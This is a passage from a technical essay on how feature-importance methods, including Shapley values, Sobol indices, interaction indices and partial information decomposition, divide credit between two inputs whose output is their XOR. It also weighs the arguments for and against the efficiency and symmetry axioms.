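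The choice of value function matters more for other logical functions than for XOR. Let Y be the AND of two fair bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. Under the Berkelmans-Pries measure, each bit is worth 2/3 alone and the pair is worth 1, so the interaction term is −1/3 and the inputs look partly redundant. Under mutual information, each bit is worth about 0.31 alone and the pair about 0.81, so the interaction term is about +0.19 and the inputs look synergistic. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of value function the most important decision in designing an importance score, more important than the rule for dividing the value. For XOR, the division rule matters more, because value functions that can detect the dependence give the same values up to a change of scale.

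Pries and colleagues argue that the two inputs should receive the same score because they "fulfill the same role", and that the scores should sum to 1 because the inputs together determine Y completely. They call this division logical and desirable, but concede that the "correct" values are subjective. Their two arguments apply the symmetry and efficiency axioms to one dataset, and each needs its own defense.

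### An equal role does not fix the amount

The symmetry argument supports zero, half and full credit for each input equally well, because (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1) all give the two inputs equal credit. People who defend different answers can accept everything Pries and colleagues say about equal roles and still disagree about the total.

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) dropped efficiency but kept linearity and symmetry. They added two mild conditions. If adding inputs never lowers v, no score may be negative. If the inputs never interact, each input's score must equal its value alone. Many scores meet these conditions, and Dubey and colleagues call them semivalues. With two inputs, every semivalue is a weighted average of an input's first and last gains. On XOR the first gain is 0 and the last is 1, so the score equals the weight on the last gain,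 which can be any number from 0 to 1.

Scoring each input alone puts all the weight on the gain from adding it first, and removing it and refitting puts all the weight on the gain from adding it last. Both methods are semivalues, so they satisfy three of the Shapley value's four axioms (linearity, symmetry and dummy), but they lack efficiency. Scoring each input by its largest gain over all sets also gives each XOR bit full credit, but this method is not a semivalue because a maximum is not linear.

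The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency in games of every size, but two-bit XOR is too small to show this. The Banzhaf value, another semivalue, averages an input's gain equally over every set of the other inputs, whereas the Shapley value averages it equally over every order in which the inputs can be added. With two inputs the weights are the same, so each XOR bit again scores 1/2. For the parity of three bits, adding a bit produces a gain of 1 only when both others are already present, which is one of four possible sets. Each bit's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, and the three sum to 3/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. A method can therefore pass Pries and colleagues' XOR test without satisfying efficiency in general.

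The disagreement can also be seen as one about what the scores should add up to. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) replaces efficiency with a looser requirement that the scores sum to some specified quantity, which need not be the value of all the inputs. On XOR, symmetry makes the two bits' scores equal, so each bit gets no credit if the total is 0, half if it is 1, and full credit if it is 2.

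The right total depends on what the scores are for. Dubey and colleagues explain that interest in values without efficiency came from attempts to "describe the prospects of playing different roles in a game". They contrast this with fair division, where they think efficiency is a natural requirement. This distinction weakens the argument from equal roles. Someone who wants to measure the role of X1 has no obvious reason to make the scores sum to 1. That requirement makes sense only when there is something to divide, such as the 1 bit of information that the two inputs provide together.

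### Objections to a fixed total

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) reject efficiency as a general requirement. They see no reason why importance should be additive, and say we might expect it not to be when inputs interact. XOR is an extreme case because all of its value comes from the interaction between its two inputs.

Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that Shapley values also come from fitting an additive approximation to v, in which the value of a set is the sum of its members' scores. With half credit each, this approximation gives the correct value for the pair but predicts 1/2 for each XOR bit alone, when the true value is 0. With the empty set fixed at 0, scores of 1/3 each would have a smaller total squared error over the other three sets, but they would give the pair only 2/3. Efficiency makes the scores exact for the full set of inputs but less accurate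 for the smaller sets. The full set is probably what matters to an analyst who will always have both bits, but an analyst choosing which columns to buy may care more about the smaller sets.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why an importance score should depend on every possible submodel, since most submodels predict badly. On XOR, half the weight goes to a comparison between a model with no inputs and a model with one input that is useless by itself, and both can only guess. But the second model's failure distinguishes an XOR bit from an input that determines Y by itself, which a removal score does not do.

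Verdinelli and Wasserman's preferred measure does ignore it. The measure is a removal score under squared error, divided by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For an XOR bit both quantities are 1/4, so the score is 1. If Y equals X1, X1 also scores 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman would defend this with their complaint that a Shapley value, unlike a removal score, has no clear meaning. They also doubt that an input with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important.

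Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar objection to efficiency. They say that its additivity constraint may be undesirable when inputs are correlated or interact non-linearly, and that it can distort importance. The distortion claim is hard to assess for XOR because it requires a correct score other than 1/2, and they regard importance as inherently subjective. Their example of a misleading Shapley value depends on correlation, but the XOR bits are independent, so the case against half credit has to rest on the interaction alone.

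Kumar and colleagues dispute the claim that the axioms leave only one way to divide the credit. They say that for any two of their three axioms, another way of allocating the total satisfies those two but not the third. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the other axioms, because the sum of two games has no clear meaning. Their example of a rule without additivity gives zero to inputs that never add anything and divides the total equally among the others.

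This is a good objection to the Shapley value as a general method, but it does not change the answer for XOR. Their alternative rule also gives each bit 1/2, because neither bit is useless. Any other rule does the same if it keeps symmetry and its shares add up to exactly the total, whatever it does with the remaining axioms. Of Kumar and colleagues' three axioms, only symmetry affects the result, and dropping it leads to unequal shares. Efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, is not on their list because their definition of "allocation" already includes it.

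They have two further complaints that do apply to XOR. One is that the Shapley value divides the total evenly whenever only the full set of inputs has any value, which they call uninformative. Their example is a product of independent variables centered on zero, where each variable gets the same share of a prediction even if one is much larger than the rest. The two XOR bits don't differ in size this way but, as the comparison with the random switch showed, an equal split doesn't indicate that the bits work only together.

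The other complaint, from Kumar and colleagues, is that averaging the gains may not give a sensible summary. Each gain measures the effect of a specific change, such as using X1 instead of nothing, or adding X1 to a model that already has X2. For XOR these gains are 0 and 1, so their average is 1/2, but adding X1 never improves a prediction by 1/2. A defender can reply that averages often take values that no single case has, as when a fair bet that pays 0 or 1 is worth 1/2. But the bet's outcome is random, whereas the inputs in a dataset don't arrive in a random order. The order is introduced to divide the credit, so it can't also justify dividing it that way.

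### The case for a fixed total

Pries and colleagues intend their scores to measure how much each input contributed to the total dependency, so they consider it natural to divide the whole payoff and no more. This answers part of Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection, because the efficiency axiom is a rule for dividing a total and does not assume that inputs act additively. XOR's total can be divided even though its value function is not additive. Someone who thinks importance is not something to be divided can still object to asking how much each input contributed.

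The analogy with games supports efficiency less than it seems to. Human players may accept efficiency because they want to share all the money they have earned. In the dataset with the copy, though, each input is worth 1 alone but receives only 1/2, a deal that a human player would refuse. Pries and colleagues reply that features have no free will, so their method need not guarantee them what they could get alone. That is true, but it also means that efficiency has to be justified by its usefulness to the person reading the scores, rather than by what players would agree to.

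Il Idrissi and colleagues regard efficiency as the critical axiom for explaining models because it connects the scores to the quantity under study, so the reader knows what the scores divide up. They give the other Shapley axioms much less weight. Their argument supports scores that sum to 1 on XOR but gives no reason to make them equal, since 0.3 and 0.7 also sum to 1. They see dividing an interaction term equally as one choice among many.

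A fixed total also makes scores easier to compare. Pries and colleagues note that a score of 4.2 is impossible to interpret without knowing the upper limit. Their method keeps every score between 0 and 1. An input can score 1 only if it determines Y alone and no other input ever adds anything, which is not true of an XOR bit. But a known range is not enough to justify efficiency, because a removal score divided by the explained variance also stays between 0 and 1.

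The fixed total matters more when the XOR inputs share the credit with other inputs. In the earlier example with a two-part target, X1 and X2 together supply one bit of information and X3 supplies a second bit.

| Score, in bits | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal by refitting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The inputs together provide 2 bits, and only the Shapley values sum to that. The Shapley values also give the XOR pair the same combined credit as X3, since each supplies one bit. The pair needs two measurements to supply its bit, while X3 needs only one, so if every measurement costs the same, half credit for each XOR input reflects the information gained per measurement. Removal scores suit an engineer who wants to know which sensor most needs a backup. Losing any one of the three loses exactly one bit, so the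 engineer should rank them equally.

Efficiency also keeps the total from growing when the data contain the same information twice. Suppose an analyst adds a copy of X2 to plain XOR. The largest gain of each of the three inputs is then 1, so those scores sum to 3, although there is still only one bit to predict. Pries and colleagues prove that the sum of their scores stays the same whenever a new input adds no information. They argue that the total credit should grow only when there is more information.

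But the shares can change even when the total stays the same. Kumar and colleagues derive the Shapley values for one input alongside two identical ones, and their formula applies here. X1 gets its full gain whenever it arrives after X2 or its copy, which happens in two thirds of the orders. X2 gets credit only if it arrives after X1 and before the copy, which happens in one sixth of them.

| Input | Shapley value before copying | Shapley value after copying |
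|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Copy of X2 | not in the data | 1/6 |

Pries and colleagues prove that copying an input never raises that input's own score, and X2's score does fall when it is copied. But X1's score rises, even though neither X1 nor its relationship to Y has changed. The scores of X2 and its copy now add up to only 1/3, not the original 1/2. Treating the copies as a single input before the calculation restores 1/2 each for X1 and the combined input, but the analyst must then decide which columns count as one input.

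## Credit for the pair only

The answers so far give X1 and X2 separate numbers. Some researchers think these numbers are uninformative because the effect on Y comes from the combination. They would give 0 to X1, 0 to X2 and 1 to the pair. These scores add up to the total, and they don't depend on the symmetry axiom because no credit is divided between the inputs.

### What an equal division hides

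Kumar and colleagues called the equal division of an interaction uninformative, and *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls it "less informative". *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which equal scores are misleading. A model outputs X1 + 2 × X2 × X3, where the inputs are independent and average zero. When all three equal 1, the output is 3 and each input has a Shapley value of 1. But resetting X2 or X3 to zero lowers the output by 2, while resetting X1 lowers it by only 1. *Shapley Sets* proposes scoring X2 and X3 as a group, which would get 2.

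Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use XOR to make the argument in *Explaining Explanations*. They explained a neural network's outputs relative to a baseline of two zeros. The network's output is low for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients, a method that scores single inputs, gave the two rows identical scores. Their method, Integrated Hessians, also scores pairs of inputs, and it found a negative interaction only in the row (1, 1).

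Interaction terms show the difference clearly. In the row (1, 1), switching on either bit alone would raise the output from 0 to 1, so each bit has a term of +1. The pair has a term of −2, which cancels both. In the row (0, 0), every term is 0. The single bits have nonzero terms in the row (1, 1) because the calculation sets a missing bit to 0 instead of averaging over its values.

### Sobol indices

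Sobol indices divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs and their combinations. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states the result behind them. If the inputs are independent and the output has finite variance, the function is a sum of a constant, a piece for each input, a piece for each pair, and so on. Only one such sum has pieces that all average to zero whenever any of their inputs is unknown. For XOR it is:

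Y = 1/2 + 0 + 0 − 1/2 × (2X1 − 1) × (2X2 − 1)

The pieces for X1 and X2 are zero, and the last term is the piece for the pair. It equals 1/2 in the two rows where Y = 1 and −1/2 in the other two, so its variance is 1/4, which is the whole variance of Y. The Sobol index of a set is its piece's share of the variance, so each input has an index of 0 and the pair has an index of 1.

An input's total Sobol index adds up the shares of all the pieces that involve that input. For each XOR bit, the index is 1, the same as its removal score. The two indices sum to 2 because both include the pair's piece.

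According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), sensitivity studies in practice consider only the single-input and total indices. On XOR, such a study would report a single-input index of 0 (no credit) and a total index of 1 (full credit) for each bit. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) treats a large gap between the two indices as a sign of strong interactions. With many inputs, though, the gap shows that X1 interacts with something but doesn't identify what.

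Sobol indices put single inputs and pairs on the same scale, an advantage that *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) points out. But variances have no sign. For two fair bits, AND and OR both have indices of 1/3 for each input and 1/3 for the pair, although AND outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, while either is enough for OR. Signed interaction terms show the difference. If missing bits are set to 0, the pair's term in the row (1, 1) is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

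### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley interaction indices extend the Shapley value to sets of inputs. For a pair, they measure how much the presence of one input changes the gain of the other, given a set S of further inputs:

Δ(S) = v(S with both) − v(S with X1) − v(S with X2) + v(S)

The index is a weighted average of Δ(S) over all such sets. XOR has no other inputs, so the pair's score is its interaction term, which is 1.

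The scores for single inputs depend on the version of the index. The original, by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens (1999), gives a single input its ordinary Shapley value, so the XOR scores would be 1/2 for each input and 1 for the pair, which sum to 2 instead of the total of 1. Later versions correct this by making the scores of single inputs and larger sets together sum to the total. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes one of them, n-Shapley values. Another is the Shapley-Taylor index, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) compare with other indices in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Both give each XOR input 0 and the pair 1.

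Some interaction methods give part of the pair's credit to the single inputs. Baniecki and colleagues show that the "serial" Shapley value, which applies the Shapley formula to its own output, includes interactions in the scores of single inputs. On XOR it would give each input 1/4 and the pair 1/2. They find the same kind of problem in Integrated Hessians.

Baniecki and colleagues also prove that an input's Shapley value equals its own score plus half the score of every pair it belongs to. Anyone who has the pair's score can therefore calculate half credit, but half credit isn't enough to recover the pair's score, as the random switch and the copy showed earlier. This is probably the best argument for reporting the pair.

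The pair's score also doesn't depend on the rule used to divide it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, for a given baseline, a function can be split into pure interactions in only one way. A pure interaction is zero whenever any of its inputs is at its baseline value. People who divide these interactions differently among the inputs can therefore still agree on what the interactions are.

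The Set Attribution axiom in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives credit to whole groups of inputs. If a model is a sum of parts that use separate inputs, each group gets the full value of its part, including any effects its inputs have alone. XOR's pair gets 1 whether credit is assigned by group or by interaction term. For OR in the row (1, 1), the group gets 1, whereas the interaction terms are +1 for each bit and −1 for the pair.

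A critic could object that, with only two inputs, these scores restate the value function instead of summarizing it. XOR's scores of 0, 0 and 1 are just v(1), v(2) and v(1,2).

### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the mutual information between the inputs and Y into redundant information (available from either input), information unique to each input, and synergy. With two inputs, these parts must satisfy three equations:

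- I(X1; Y) = redundant + unique to X1
- I(X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X2
- I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergy

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition, usually of redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one.

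The choice hardly matters on XOR. Redundancy, the information that both inputs carry separately, cannot exceed what either carries alone, which is 0 bits. If no part may be negative, redundancy must be 0. The first two equations then make both unique parts 0, and the third leaves 1 bit of synergy.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives the general rule for two inputs. If no part is negative, redundancy is at most the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y), and at least the larger of 0 and I(X1; Y) + I(X2; Y) − I(X1, X2; Y). For XOR both limits are 0, so XOR can't help anyone choose between the existing measures. For AND, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits and synergy from 0.19 to 0.50, and the measures give different values within those ranges.

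Some measures allow negative parts, which their defenders interpret as misinformation. For example, a redundancy of −0.2 bits on XOR would give each input 0.2 bits of unique information and leave only 0.8 bits of synergy.

### One bit of synergy, reported twice

Hi-Fi, short for "High-order Interactions for Feature Importance", goes back to scoring single inputs but gives each one three scores. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, calculate them from an input's gains over different sets of the others:

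- **Unique:** the smallest gain over any set.
- **Redundant:** the gain when the input comes first, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain, minus the gain when the input comes first.

The three scores sum to the largest gain, the score that Catav and colleagues defend. An XOR bit has a first gain of 0, a smallest gain of 0 and a largest gain of 1, so its unique and redundant scores are 0 and its synergistic score is 1. Hi-Fi gives each bit full credit but labels all of it as synergy. If Y equals X1 and the data include a copy of X1, then X1 and its copy each get a redundant score of 1 and unique and synergistic scores of 0.

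The two synergy scores add up to 2, although there is only 1 bit to explain. Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2026) get the same numbers for XOR in *Functional Information Decomposition*, with 1 bit of synergy in total and 1 bit of "solo-synergy" (the synergy that disappears without a given input) for each input. They regard the double counting as natural because synergy always needs at least two inputs.

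Van Santen and colleagues prove that for two inputs, the version of Hi-Fi based on mutual information is the partial information decomposition with the smallest redundancy and synergy that the equations allow without negative parts. Both inputs' synergy scores are the same term, so adding them would count it twice.

With more inputs, it is harder to say how often each bit of synergy appears. With three inputs, the solo-synergies can sum to less than twice the total synergy, although Bohm and colleagues state that they always sum to at least that much. One example has three fair bits as inputs and a target with two parts, the XOR of X1 and X2 and the XOR of X1 and X3. No input alone is informative, so all 2 bits of information are synergy. If any one input is removed, the other two still provide 1 bit, so each solo-synergy is 1 bit and their sum is 3 bits, which is less than twice the total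 synergy of 2 bits.

Hi-Fi's three scores can show why an input ranks highly. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues, 2025) applies Hi-Fi to 6,497 wines with quality ratings. Density, volatile acidity and residual sugar had the highest Shapley scores. Hi-Fi ranked residual sugar among the most synergistic properties and volatile acidity among the most redundant, while density scored highly on all three measures. The analysis used linear regression, which cannot represent XOR, so the synergy must come from correlations between the wines' properties.

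Checking every set of other inputs is impractical when there are many inputs, so Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues build up the set one input at a time and stop when the next addition changes the gain no more than chance would. This works on two-bit XOR, because adding X2 raises the gain of X1 from 0 to 1. On the parity of three bits, adding either of the other bits alone leaves the gain at 0, so the search would stop immediately and find no synergy. An exhaustive search gave the same results on their real datasets, but the models they used there couldn't have represented three-bit parity.

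### What a single number for a pair conflates

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that one signed number per pair is not enough either. Analysts usually read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The paper proves a theorem about such scores for a single prediction by a perfect model on the XOR of three fair bits.

Because the average output stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known, the only nonzero interaction term belongs to all three together. It is +1/2 when Y = 1 and −1/2 when Y = 0. The theorem divides pair scores into two families:

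- "Faithful" indices, such as Shapley-Taylor, give every pair 0, because they keep the effect at the level of the three bits.
- "Projective" indices, such as the original Shapley interaction index, give every pair +1/4 when Y = 1 and −1/4 when Y = 0.

The 1/4 arises because Δ(S) is ±1/2 when S contains the third bit and 0 when it does not, and each case has half the weight. In half the rows, someone who follows the usual reading would therefore see redundancy between bits that share no information.

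The paper's alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, calculates Hi-Fi's three scores for a fixed model by replacing missing inputs with random values instead of retraining. Each of the three bits gets a unique score of 0, a redundant score of 0 and a synergistic score of 1/2. The 1/2 is the squared error of a perfect model that receives a random bit, as in the earlier shuffling example.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and the paper says that it is not a universal impossibility result. The score of 0 for each pair misleads only an analyst who ignores the score for all three bits, which contains the whole effect. Baniecki and colleagues note that a Shapley-Taylor index that stops at pairs assigns larger interactions to the pairs, and by their formula each pair would then get ±1/6, not 0. The alternative also loses information. It gives each input the same scores of 0, 0 and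 1/2 in two-bit XOR, so the scores don't show how many inputs have to combine.

In the first experiment, small neural networks learned three-bit XOR with one irrelevant input added. The paper reports that its scores were 320 to 412 times as large as standard pair scores. These ratios are weak evidence that the new scores are accurate, because they only show how small the standard scores are by comparison. The theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 against 1/4) for the original Shapley interaction index, but the experiment gave 411, possibly because averaging over rows cancelled positive and negative scores.

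A test on artificial data with eight inputs is more useful because the role of each input was known. The new scores correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for unique information and 0.91 for synergy between pairs, but at only 0.26 for redundancy between pairs, which is poor for a method meant to separate synergy from redundancy.

The paper also scored ten attention heads (components that move information between words) in the language model GPT-2, on a task of choosing the right one of two names. One head lowered performance by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten left working, but raised it by up to 0.78 alongside certain others. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this. On chest X-rays, the method beat GradCAM, a standard method, at finding regions whose removal changed the model's output, but was no better overall at locating disease.

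### The costs, and the defenders' replies

Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 1,023 sets in all, and each additional input roughly doubles the number of sets. The number of parts in a partial information decomposition grows even faster, from 4 with two inputs to 18 with three and 166 with four. Baniecki and colleagues warn that even a list limited to small sets becomes hard to read.

Defenders reply that nobody has to calculate or read every term. *Faith-Shap* (2022) suggests scoring only a chosen list of possible interactions, but choosing that list is difficult with XOR because neither bit appears important alone. Baniecki and colleagues break down one input's score by partner, so the reader sees only that input's interactions. This still requires a score that detects the interaction, such as the Shapley value.

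With more than two inputs, there are also several ways to define a pair's score. *Faith-Shap* points out that the Shapley axioms extend naturally to sets of inputs but no longer determine a single score. On three-bit XOR, for example, different definitions give pair scores of 0, ±1/6 and ±1/4.

Partial information decomposition has a deeper problem, which Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) demonstrate with the XOR table in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*. In their example, all three columns are inputs and the target is the entire row, which contains 2 bits. Each column's bit is available either from that column or from the other two together. Under several widely accepted axioms, the decomposition therefore contains three separate parts of 1 bit each, which sum to 3 bits rather than 2. Lyu and colleagues also prove that no general rule can recover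 the total from the parts, because two systems can have identical parts but different totals.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three other basic requirements cannot all hold: information about a two-part target adds up part by part, no term of the decomposition is negative, and relabelling values changes nothing.

One reply is to merge the inputs into two groups. Bohm and colleagues show that, when the inputs are independent, merging all the inputs except X1 does not change the scores of X1. Van Santen and colleagues' results for two inputs also hold for any two merged groups. But the results for different groupings may conflict. In random distributions with three or four inputs, the version with the least synergy could not hold for all groupings at once in 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution. Two-bit XOR avoids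 these problems because it has only one possible grouping.

The remaining drawback is that a score for the pair doesn't rank the individual inputs. Someone who has to drop one of several medical tests, for example, needs to compare them one by one. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) argues for a single number per input, which requires combining an input's gains over many sets.

A defender can answer that the pair's score should come first, and that the user can then derive whichever single score suits the decision. The total Sobol index measures what is lost by dropping an input, and half the pair's score gives each input an equal share of the credit. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 supply one bit through XOR and X3 supplies another by itself. A report on pairs would show 1 bit for X3, 1 bit for X1 and X2 together, and nothing for X1 or X2 alone. A doctor could see from this report that ordering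 X1 without X2 wastes money, which a ranking of the three tests would not show.

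## Unequal shares for the two inputs

Without the symmetry axiom, the two inputs can receive unequal shares of the credit for XOR, even if the shares must still add up to 1. The value function gives no reason to favour either bit, so researchers have looked for a reason in the order of the inputs, in weights that the analyst chooses, and in the path that the inputs follow from one value to another.

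Game theory's standard test of stability doesn't narrow the choice of shares. A division is in the "core" if no group of players could get more by leaving. An XOR bit is worth nothing alone, so every division with non-negative shares that sum to 1 is in the core. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) reports that for value functions with no negative interaction terms, such as XOR's, reordering or reweighting the players produces exactly the divisions in the core.

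### Putting the inputs in order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the Shapley value's average over orders of arrival but let the analyst decide how much each order counts. If the order "X1, then X2" has weight w and the reverse order has weight 1 − w, the XOR shares are:

- X1: w × [v(1) − v(none)] + (1 − w) × [v(1,2) − v(2)] = 1 − w
- X2: w × [v(1,2) − v(1)] + (1 − w) × [v(2) − v(none)] = w

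If X1 must come first, w = 1 and the shares are (0, 1). If X2 must come first, they are (1, 0).

Frye and colleagues want causal knowledge to set the weights. Their "distal" version puts causes before their effects, and their "proximate" version puts effects first. They argue against symmetry using an example with redundant inputs. If X1 causes X2 and fully determines it, an analyst may want X1 to get all the credit, which it does when it comes first. On XOR, however, X1 gets no credit when it comes first.

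In Frye and colleagues' census experiment, a neural network predicted whether people earned over $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features in the ordering. None of the four scored lower than under the ordinary Shapley value, and sex rose from a fairly small score to the largest because it helps predict later features such as occupation. But on XOR, placing an input first lowers its score from 1/2 to 0. An analyst who uses the distal version to find root causes would therefore miss one that works only in combination with a later input.

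In the standard XOR dataset, X1 and X2 are separate coin flips, so neither causes the other. Frye and colleagues use equal weights when they know of no causal order, which gives each bit 1/2. If the bits arrive at different times, their method can use that order too.

Frye and colleagues tested scores based on time order on one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps, using a network trained to detect epileptic seizures. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little new information. The sum of the scores up to a given step also closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained on only those steps. The XOR shares of 0 and 1 can be read the same way, because a predictor is still guessing after the first bit and is certain after the second.

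### Whether the later input deserves the credit

For some questions, the later input should get the credit. Frye and colleagues test for discrimination in college admissions by placing gender after department, so that gender's score measures what gender adds once the department is known. In their artificial data, gender scored zero when admissions were fair and above zero when unrecorded referrals favoured men. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, because gender generally gets some credit in both.

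This test would be essential if admissions followed an XOR rule. Suppose applicants' gender and department are independent fair coin flips, and a college admits only women to one department and only men to the other. Half the women and half the men get in, so knowing only an applicant's gender doesn't help predict admission. Gender therefore gets no credit if it is placed before department, but it gets all the credit if it is placed after, which correctly exposes the discrimination.

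People also tend to hold the later of two independent events responsible. *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues) describes a 1990 experiment by Miller and Gunasegaram in which two players flip coins in turn and win only if the coins match, which is XOR with its labels swapped. When the coins didn't match, 92% of participants thought the first player would be more likely to blame the second than the other way round. Killingberg (2023) repeated the experiment with 211 participants for a bachelor's thesis, and they too found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently.

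One explanation, from the psychologist Barbara Spellman, is that people credit an event by how much it changes the probability of the outcome. The first flip leaves the chance of winning at 50%, and the second moves it to 0% or 100%. An asymmetric Shapley value for a single prediction uses the same arithmetic when X1 comes first. Timing also affects how people assign causes in other settings. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, when two people logged in to a computer simultaneously, 81.5% of participants named both as causes, but only 39.5% did so when one logged in after the other.

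However, there are good reasons not to base a general scoring rule on these judgments. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, point out that a simple counterfactual test treats the events in a chain equally, since removing any one of them would have changed the outcome. Likewise, flipping either bit in XOR changes the output in every row. Spellman's model also fails in some cases. If someone takes a fatal dose of poison but then dies in a car crash, people name the crash as the cause, although the poison had already made death almost certain.

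Gerstenberg and Lagnado also had people judge teams of three athletes who competed in turn. The last athlete got less credit or blame if the team's result was already certain, but only if the athlete knew this. Columns of data have nothing equivalent to the athlete's knowledge.

The split (0, 1) is therefore easiest to justify when the predictor receives the bits in sequence, or when the question specifies an order, as the discrimination test does. Even then, X1's share of zero doesn't mean that X1 is unnecessary.

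### Weights from outside the data

*On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) begins with two players who can earn one unit of profit together and nothing alone, which is XOR's value function. Kalai and Samet note that the players might not share equally, because one may represent more people, be better at bargaining or have to put in more effort. A weighted Shapley value divides each interaction term in proportion to weights assigned to the players. If X1 has weight 3 and X2 has weight 1, their XOR shares are 3/4 and 1/4.

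For input data, cost is the closest equivalent to effort. If one laboratory supplies X1 and another supplies X2, and X1 costs three times as much to measure, they might agree to divide a joint payment 3 to 1. The same weights would mislead someone deciding which measurements to buy, since X1 would look more important only because it costs more.

Another possible reason for unequal shares is that only one input can be controlled. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open, and the operator can reach only the first. Giving that valve all the credit shows the operator where to act, but it doesn't mean that the second valve has no effect on failures.

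On XOR, a weighted Shapley value just returns the analyst's weights, rescaled to sum to 1. Kalai and Samet acknowledge that their axioms don't determine which weights to use, but the axioms do require some consistency. Their "partnership" axiom covers groups of inputs that contribute nothing until the group is complete, such as the two XOR bits. The group's credit must be split in the same proportions as if the group were the only source of credit. An analyst who chooses 3 to 1 for plain XOR must therefore keep that ratio when XOR is one part of a larger target.

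A less arbitrary way to set the weights is to count the columns behind each input. Suppose X1 is the parity of three raw bits, while X2 is one raw bit. Y is then the parity of four raw bits, each with a Shapley value of 1/4, so X1 gets 3/4. Kalai and Samet prove a general version of this result for players who represent groups and can act only if every member takes part.

The effect reverses if any one member of the group is enough. In the earlier example with a copy of X2, the two copies received only 1/3 between them. Representing an input with more columns can therefore raise or lower its share, depending on whether the model needs all of them. In both cases the unequal shares come from applying symmetry to individual columns, so they are not an argument against symmetry.

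Kalai and Samet show that an XOR bit's weighted share equals its probability of arriving last in a suitably weighted random order. If X1 has weight 3 and X2 has weight 1, X1 arrives last three quarters of the time and gets 3/4 of the credit. They also describe a second family of weighted values, intended for sharing costs, that reverses every order. On XOR, the same weights in this family give X1 1/4 and X2 3/4, so the analyst must choose a family as well as the weights.

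Kalai and Samet's comparison of the two families leads to an argument for equal shares that doesn't assume symmetry. The cost-sharing family has its own version of the partnership axiom, which covers groups where any one member has the same effect as the whole group, as with copies of an input. With three or more inputs, only the ordinary Shapley value satisfies both versions along with efficiency, additivity, the dummy axiom and a requirement that useful inputs get positive scores when adding inputs never lowers v. If we add an irrelevant coin flip to XOR as a third input, X1 and X2 must get 1/2 each, and any other split violates at least one of these requirements.

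### The path from one case to another

*Aumann-SHAP* divides the credit for a change in a model's output, such as when a loan application goes from rejected to accepted. It calls equal division "blind to geometry" because the calculation uses only each input's start and end values. Between those values, one input may activate the interaction early while another benefits from it later.

The method breaks each input's move into small steps and treats every step as a player. It calculates the Shapley value of each step and adds up the values for each input. With one step per input, the inputs share the credit equally. As the steps get smaller, an input's share approaches the interaction's rate of change with respect to that input, added up as all the inputs move together from start to end.

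For example, let the output be x1 × x2², with both inputs moving from 0 to 1. When both have reached t, the rate of change is t² for x1 and 2t² for x2. Adding these up gives:

- Share of x1: ∫ t² dt from 0 to 1 = 1/3
- Share of x2: ∫ 2t² dt from 0 to 1 = 2/3

Equal division gives each input 1/2, while the new method gave 0.333 and 0.667 with 50 steps per input. On a German dataset of loan applicants, the new method changed the ranking of features in 17 of 138 cases.

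XOR's bits have no values between 0 and 1, so they have no path of this kind. For such inputs, *Aumann-SHAP* takes a weighted average of the model's outputs at the two end values. When the bits are fractions t1 and t2 of the way from 0 to 1, averaging over both gives an output of t1 + t2 − 2 × t1 × t2. The last term is the interaction, which reaches −2 at (1, 1). Along the path, where both fractions equal t, its rate of change with respect to either bit is −2t. Each bit therefore gets −1, an equal share, and the argument from geometry does not apply to two-bit XOR.

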